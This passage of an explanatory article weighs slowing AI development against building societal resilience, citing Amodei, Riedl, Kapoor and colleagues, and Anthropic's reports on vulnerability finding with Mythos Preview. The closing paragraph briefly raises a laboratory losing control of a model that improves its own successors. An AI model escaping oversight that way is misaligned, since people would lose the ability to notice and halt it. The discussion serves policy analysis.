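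Amodei himself rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Others doubt that there is much to slow down. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl says the big AI companies are jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. If he is right, compulsory approval would delay fewer fast improvements, but it would also prevent less harm.

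### Is resilience more important than speed?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect organisations to change more slowly than AI does, and they put more weight on society's ability to withstand harm. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In their view, hospitals, banks and governments need to prepare for capable AI however fast the laboratories choose to move.

Delaying the next model would not by itself make existing software safer. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The bottleneck in defence had already moved from finding flaws to fixing them. If a hospital's systems went unrepaired during the delay, an attacker could still exploit them with a model as good as today's.

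Delay can help, though, if people use the time to make repairs. Anthropic says that postponing its next training run let it move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A hospital would also need money and engineers to make such repairs.

Resilience is probably the better investment against misuse of capabilities that will spread to many developers, because one laboratory's approval process can't hold those capabilities back for long. Resilience offers less protection against a laboratory losing control of a model that is improving its own successors. Better-defended hospitals and banks would limit the harm such a model could do outside the laboratory, but people inside would still have to notice the problem and be able to stop the next step of improvement.
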